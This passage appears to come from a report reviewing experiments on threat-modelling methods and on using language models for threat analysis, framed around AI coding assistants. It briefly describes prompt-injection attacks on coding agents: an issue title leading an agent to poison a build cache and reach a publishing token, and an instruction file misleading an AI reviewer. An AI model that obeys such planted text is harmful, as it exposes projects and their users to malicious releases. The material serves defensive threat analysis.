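In the original experiment, STRIDE per element had significantly higher recall, but the differences in speed and precision were not significant. In the replication, STRIDE per interaction was slightly faster and slightly more precise, but again the differences were not significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two procedures were equivalent, defined as within 0.5 correct threats an hour and 5 percentage points of precision, but could not establish that they were. The replication had only 22 teams, and it remains unclear whether one procedure is better.

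Precision was low partly because some teams answered carelessly. At least one team in each group listed many threats without describing them, and the researchers marked these as incorrect. One team had 63 incorrect threats.

Students in both experiments reported fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four categories. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that students may not understand how an attacker exploits a weakness to gain rights. Another possible explanation is that elevation of privilege applies only to processes in the STRIDE chart, so analysts have fewer places to look for it. Experience may also help, as Tuma and Mbaka (2022) note in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* that experts tend to cover the categories more evenly than beginners.

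The students in the original experiment were more often right about data flows that crossed a trust boundary, which supports the worked example's focus on boundaries. They made more mistakes about processes and data stores. Tampering with a store inside the system was especially hard to analyse, because the analyst has to explain how the attacker gets past the existing protections. The build cache in the Cline attack was such a store.

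### Experts looking for the most important threats

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) studied two teams of professionals, seven people in total, who analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team used STRIDE per element. The other used eSTRIDE, an extended version in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and what could harm them. They then mark these assets on the diagram, follow them from one end of the system to the other and consider only threats to the most important security goals.

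| Result | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| Threats too vague to assess | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats of high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four of the high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and four more. The researchers found more than half of the STRIDE team's entries impossible to assess because they named neither a realistic attack nor a weakness. One read, "The phone can be hacked." In a threat model of a coding assistant, "the agent could be hijacked" would be just as unhelpful. A useful entry would state whose text reaches the agent, which of the agent's permissions the attacker would use and what harm would follow.

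Each method had only one team, so the difference could come from the people. The STRIDE team had one member fewer and finished about an hour early, so it might have found more if it had continued. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues later reported on two companies in *Finding security threats that matter*. Teams found threats at the same rate with each method, but those using eSTRIDE again found twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect on quality. The preprint by Tuma et al. reports 15 participants, so the result is still tentative.

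For a coding assistant, an analyst could start with the publishing token and follow it through every job that handles it. At Cline, this would have led to the nightly release job, and from there to the cache that the issue-sorting agent could also change.

However, analysts using eSTRIDE skip threats to elements they assume a security mechanism already protects. This shortcut would be dangerous when analysing AI coding assistants, because they could miss flaws such as Plugin4Shell and GhostApproval, in which the mechanism itself failed.

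### Experiments with attack trees

There is less evidence about attack trees. Opdahl and Sindre compared them with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the experiment had 63 students, and those using attack trees tended to identify more threats. Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct, so some of the extra ones may have been mistakes. When Karpati and colleagues later compared the two methods in an industrial setting, participants using attack trees again identified more threats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

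Counting threats is also a limited way to judge an attack tree, because the tree's main purpose is to show how steps combine. Someone could list every step of the Cline attack and still miss the route from the issue title to the publishing token. A better test would check whether people connect the steps with the right AND, OR and SAND nodes, and whether they notice when two branches share a leaf.

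In the newspaper study, students had threat trees drawn by others in front of them and still failed to report most of the applicable leaves. The leaves they missed varied. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of leaves overwhelmed the students, with up to 16 for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service. A team that reuses a large published tree may therefore do better to divide its branches among several people.

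### Three AI-aware methods on one company's system

Experiments with ordinary STRIDE cannot show whether methods designed for AI work better. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three such methods on the small company's system that turns customers' emails into market reports. They searched the research literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 results to eight relevant publications and chose three methods:

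- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** groups assets into data, models, processes and their environment, and lists threats to each group based on STRIDE.
- **ADMIn** looks for attacks on an AI system's datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** adds assets such as prompts and trained models to a data flow diagram. Its software uses public catalogues of attacks to help identify threats.

The researchers applied the methods themselves and compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications:

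| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Poisoning of data or models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper handling of output | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| Leakage of the system prompt | No | No | No |
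| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine applicable risks, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. The framework did not list prompt injection, the best-known attack on language models, although emails from outsiders go straight into the company's system.

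Two of the gaps are especially serious for coding assistants. In the company's system, excessive agency might lead to a wrong report or a badly handled email, but in a coding agent it might lead to a malicious release. The agent that sorted issues for Cline did not need a shell that could run arbitrary commands, and anyone checking it for excessive agency would have questioned that access.

The company rents its language models, so a compromised supplier could harm its reports. A software project faces the same risk from its suppliers, and it could also pass the harm on to the users it supplies. A diagram of the model alone would leave out a supplier like the one whose exposed key led to the attack on Cursor's marketplace.

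The gap in output handling also matters, because in most of the exploitable GitHub workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed, a script acted on a model's answer. An analyst who considers only what goes into the model would miss such attacks.

The study's design may have made the supply-chain gap look larger, because the researchers left out the parts of the system without generative AI. They also decided which threats matched which OWASP risks and left doubtful matches blank. They did not apply ordinary STRIDE for comparison, so the study cannot show whether the AI-aware methods improve on it. All three methods date from 2024, before many of the attacks on coding agents.

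Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on seven criteria. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every criterion, including the effort needed for regular use. It covered the same four risks as ADMIn, so coverage cannot explain its higher ratings. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that its software and more detailed catalogue explain them. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving people, such as trusting a model's answer too much.

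None of the seven had used the methods, so their ratings show only which approach looked most practical. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team would have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. Others asked for templates, a short training session and a link to the system they already use to track their work. A team that handles no threats today may benefit more from a modest checklist that it actually uses than from a fuller method.

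### Judging threats with a diagram or a model's advice

Analysts also have to decide which threats on a list are real. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries both real and invented threats. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, they considered the data flow diagram more useful. But it had no significant effect on how well they told real threats from invented ones.

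Data flow diagrams are still worth drawing, because analysts also use them to find threats, whereas the students judged threats that someone else had already written down. The order of events may matter more for judging a threat, and a data flow diagram does not show it.

In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) tested diagrams together with advice from a language model. In a pilot study, 41 students judged threats to two systems, one involving updates to a GitHub project. Some could ask GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about each threat. Each student saw ten real threats and ten false ones. The last column below shows the average student's count of real threats accepted and false ones rejected.

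| Help available | Real threats accepted | False threats accepted | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Data flow diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with only the model's advice accepted more real threats than students with no help, but also more false ones, so both groups got about the same number of answers right. Students with both the diagram and the model did little better than guessing, which would give 10 correct answers. Each group had only about ten students, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

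All 21 students with access to GPT-3.5 accepted its first answer, and only 2 of them had practical experience in security. Current models would probably give better advice, but a beginner who accepts the first answer will still miss any remaining errors.

One of the false threats described an outsider without privileges who submits code to a GitHub project. Mbaka and Tuma counted it as false because a project can set rules that protect its branches. A very similar threat may become real if the project adds an agent that has write access and processes strangers' issues. Analysts should therefore reconsider rejected threats whenever they add an agent to a project.

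### Language models that write threat models

Threat modelling software predates language models. An early Microsoft prototype generated a very long list of threats from a data flow diagram, and the analyst had to remove those that did not apply. Its replacement listed only the STRIDE categories for each element, as the standard chart does, and the analyst had to work out the attacks. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka note that earlier research on such tools mainly examined their features, with little analysis of the reports they produce.

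Language models can also list threats. STRIDE GPT, for example, takes a description of an application and lists threats in the six STRIDE categories. This could reduce the number of missed threats, which was the main weakness in the student experiments, because a model can apply the same questions to every data flow without getting tired.

A longer list is useful only if someone can sort the real threats from the false ones. Suppose a model proposes 100 threats, of which 20 are real. If analysts accepted threats at the same rates as the students in the pilot, those with a language model's advice would accept about 19 real threats and 38 false ones, compared with about 15 real and 25 false for those without help. Either way, more than 60% of the accepted threats would be false. Half of the threats in the pilot were real, which made the task easier than sorting a list with many mistakes.

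Judging an automated tool requires knowing what share of the threats it lists are real and how many real threats it misses. The evaluation of *ASTRIDE*'s tool gives neither figure, so some of the threats that the tool added after training could be false, and the tool could still miss threats that it missed before. A convincing test would compare the tool's list with an independent one and count the false threats and the missed ones.

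A language model can also miss threats because the system description is incomplete. If a diagram leaves out the extension marketplace, the model has little reason to suggest a tampered extension. Giving it access to the project's files might reveal missing parts, but it would then also process text from outsiders. An instruction file like the one that misled an AI reviewer in *GitInject* might cause it to leave out a threat. The language model should therefore have no access to secrets and no permission to change the project, and a person should check any part of the system that it declares safe.

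Automation may be most useful for keeping a threat model up to date. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2025 concept in which a language model generates a threat model and updates it as the software changes. For a coding assistant, adding an MCP server or widening a permission could trigger a new analysis of the affected data flows. A developer would then have a few new threats to judge at a time instead of a list of several hundred.

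### Estimating what an analysis missed

None of these experiments tested people on a coding assistant, and most used students and fairly small systems. So their recall figures suggest that a careful team can miss many threats, but a particular project can't use them to estimate how many it has missed.

A project can make a rough estimate by having two analysts work separately. If the first finds *n*₁ correct threats, the second finds *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the total number *N* is approximately:

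*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

The formula assumes that the second analyst found the same share of all threats as of the first analyst's threats, which is *m* / *n*₁. In the 2019 automotive study, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with 6 in common. The formula gives a total of 26, and the teams found 19 between them, which suggests that there were about 7 more that neither team found.

The estimate is usually too low because both analysts tend to find the obvious threats, which increases the overlap. It also leaves out threats that neither analyst could have recognised. Even so, a small overlap is a clear sign that the search is incomplete. One of the two analysts could be a language model, as long as the person does not see its list first.

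Disclosed flaws could provide a stricter test. Researchers could give analysts the design of a coding assistant as it was before a disclosure such as GhostApproval and see whether they list the flaw. The correct answers would then come from real products rather than an expert's catalogue. Testing language models this way would require flaws published after the models were trained, because a model might otherwise repeat the disclosure from its training data.
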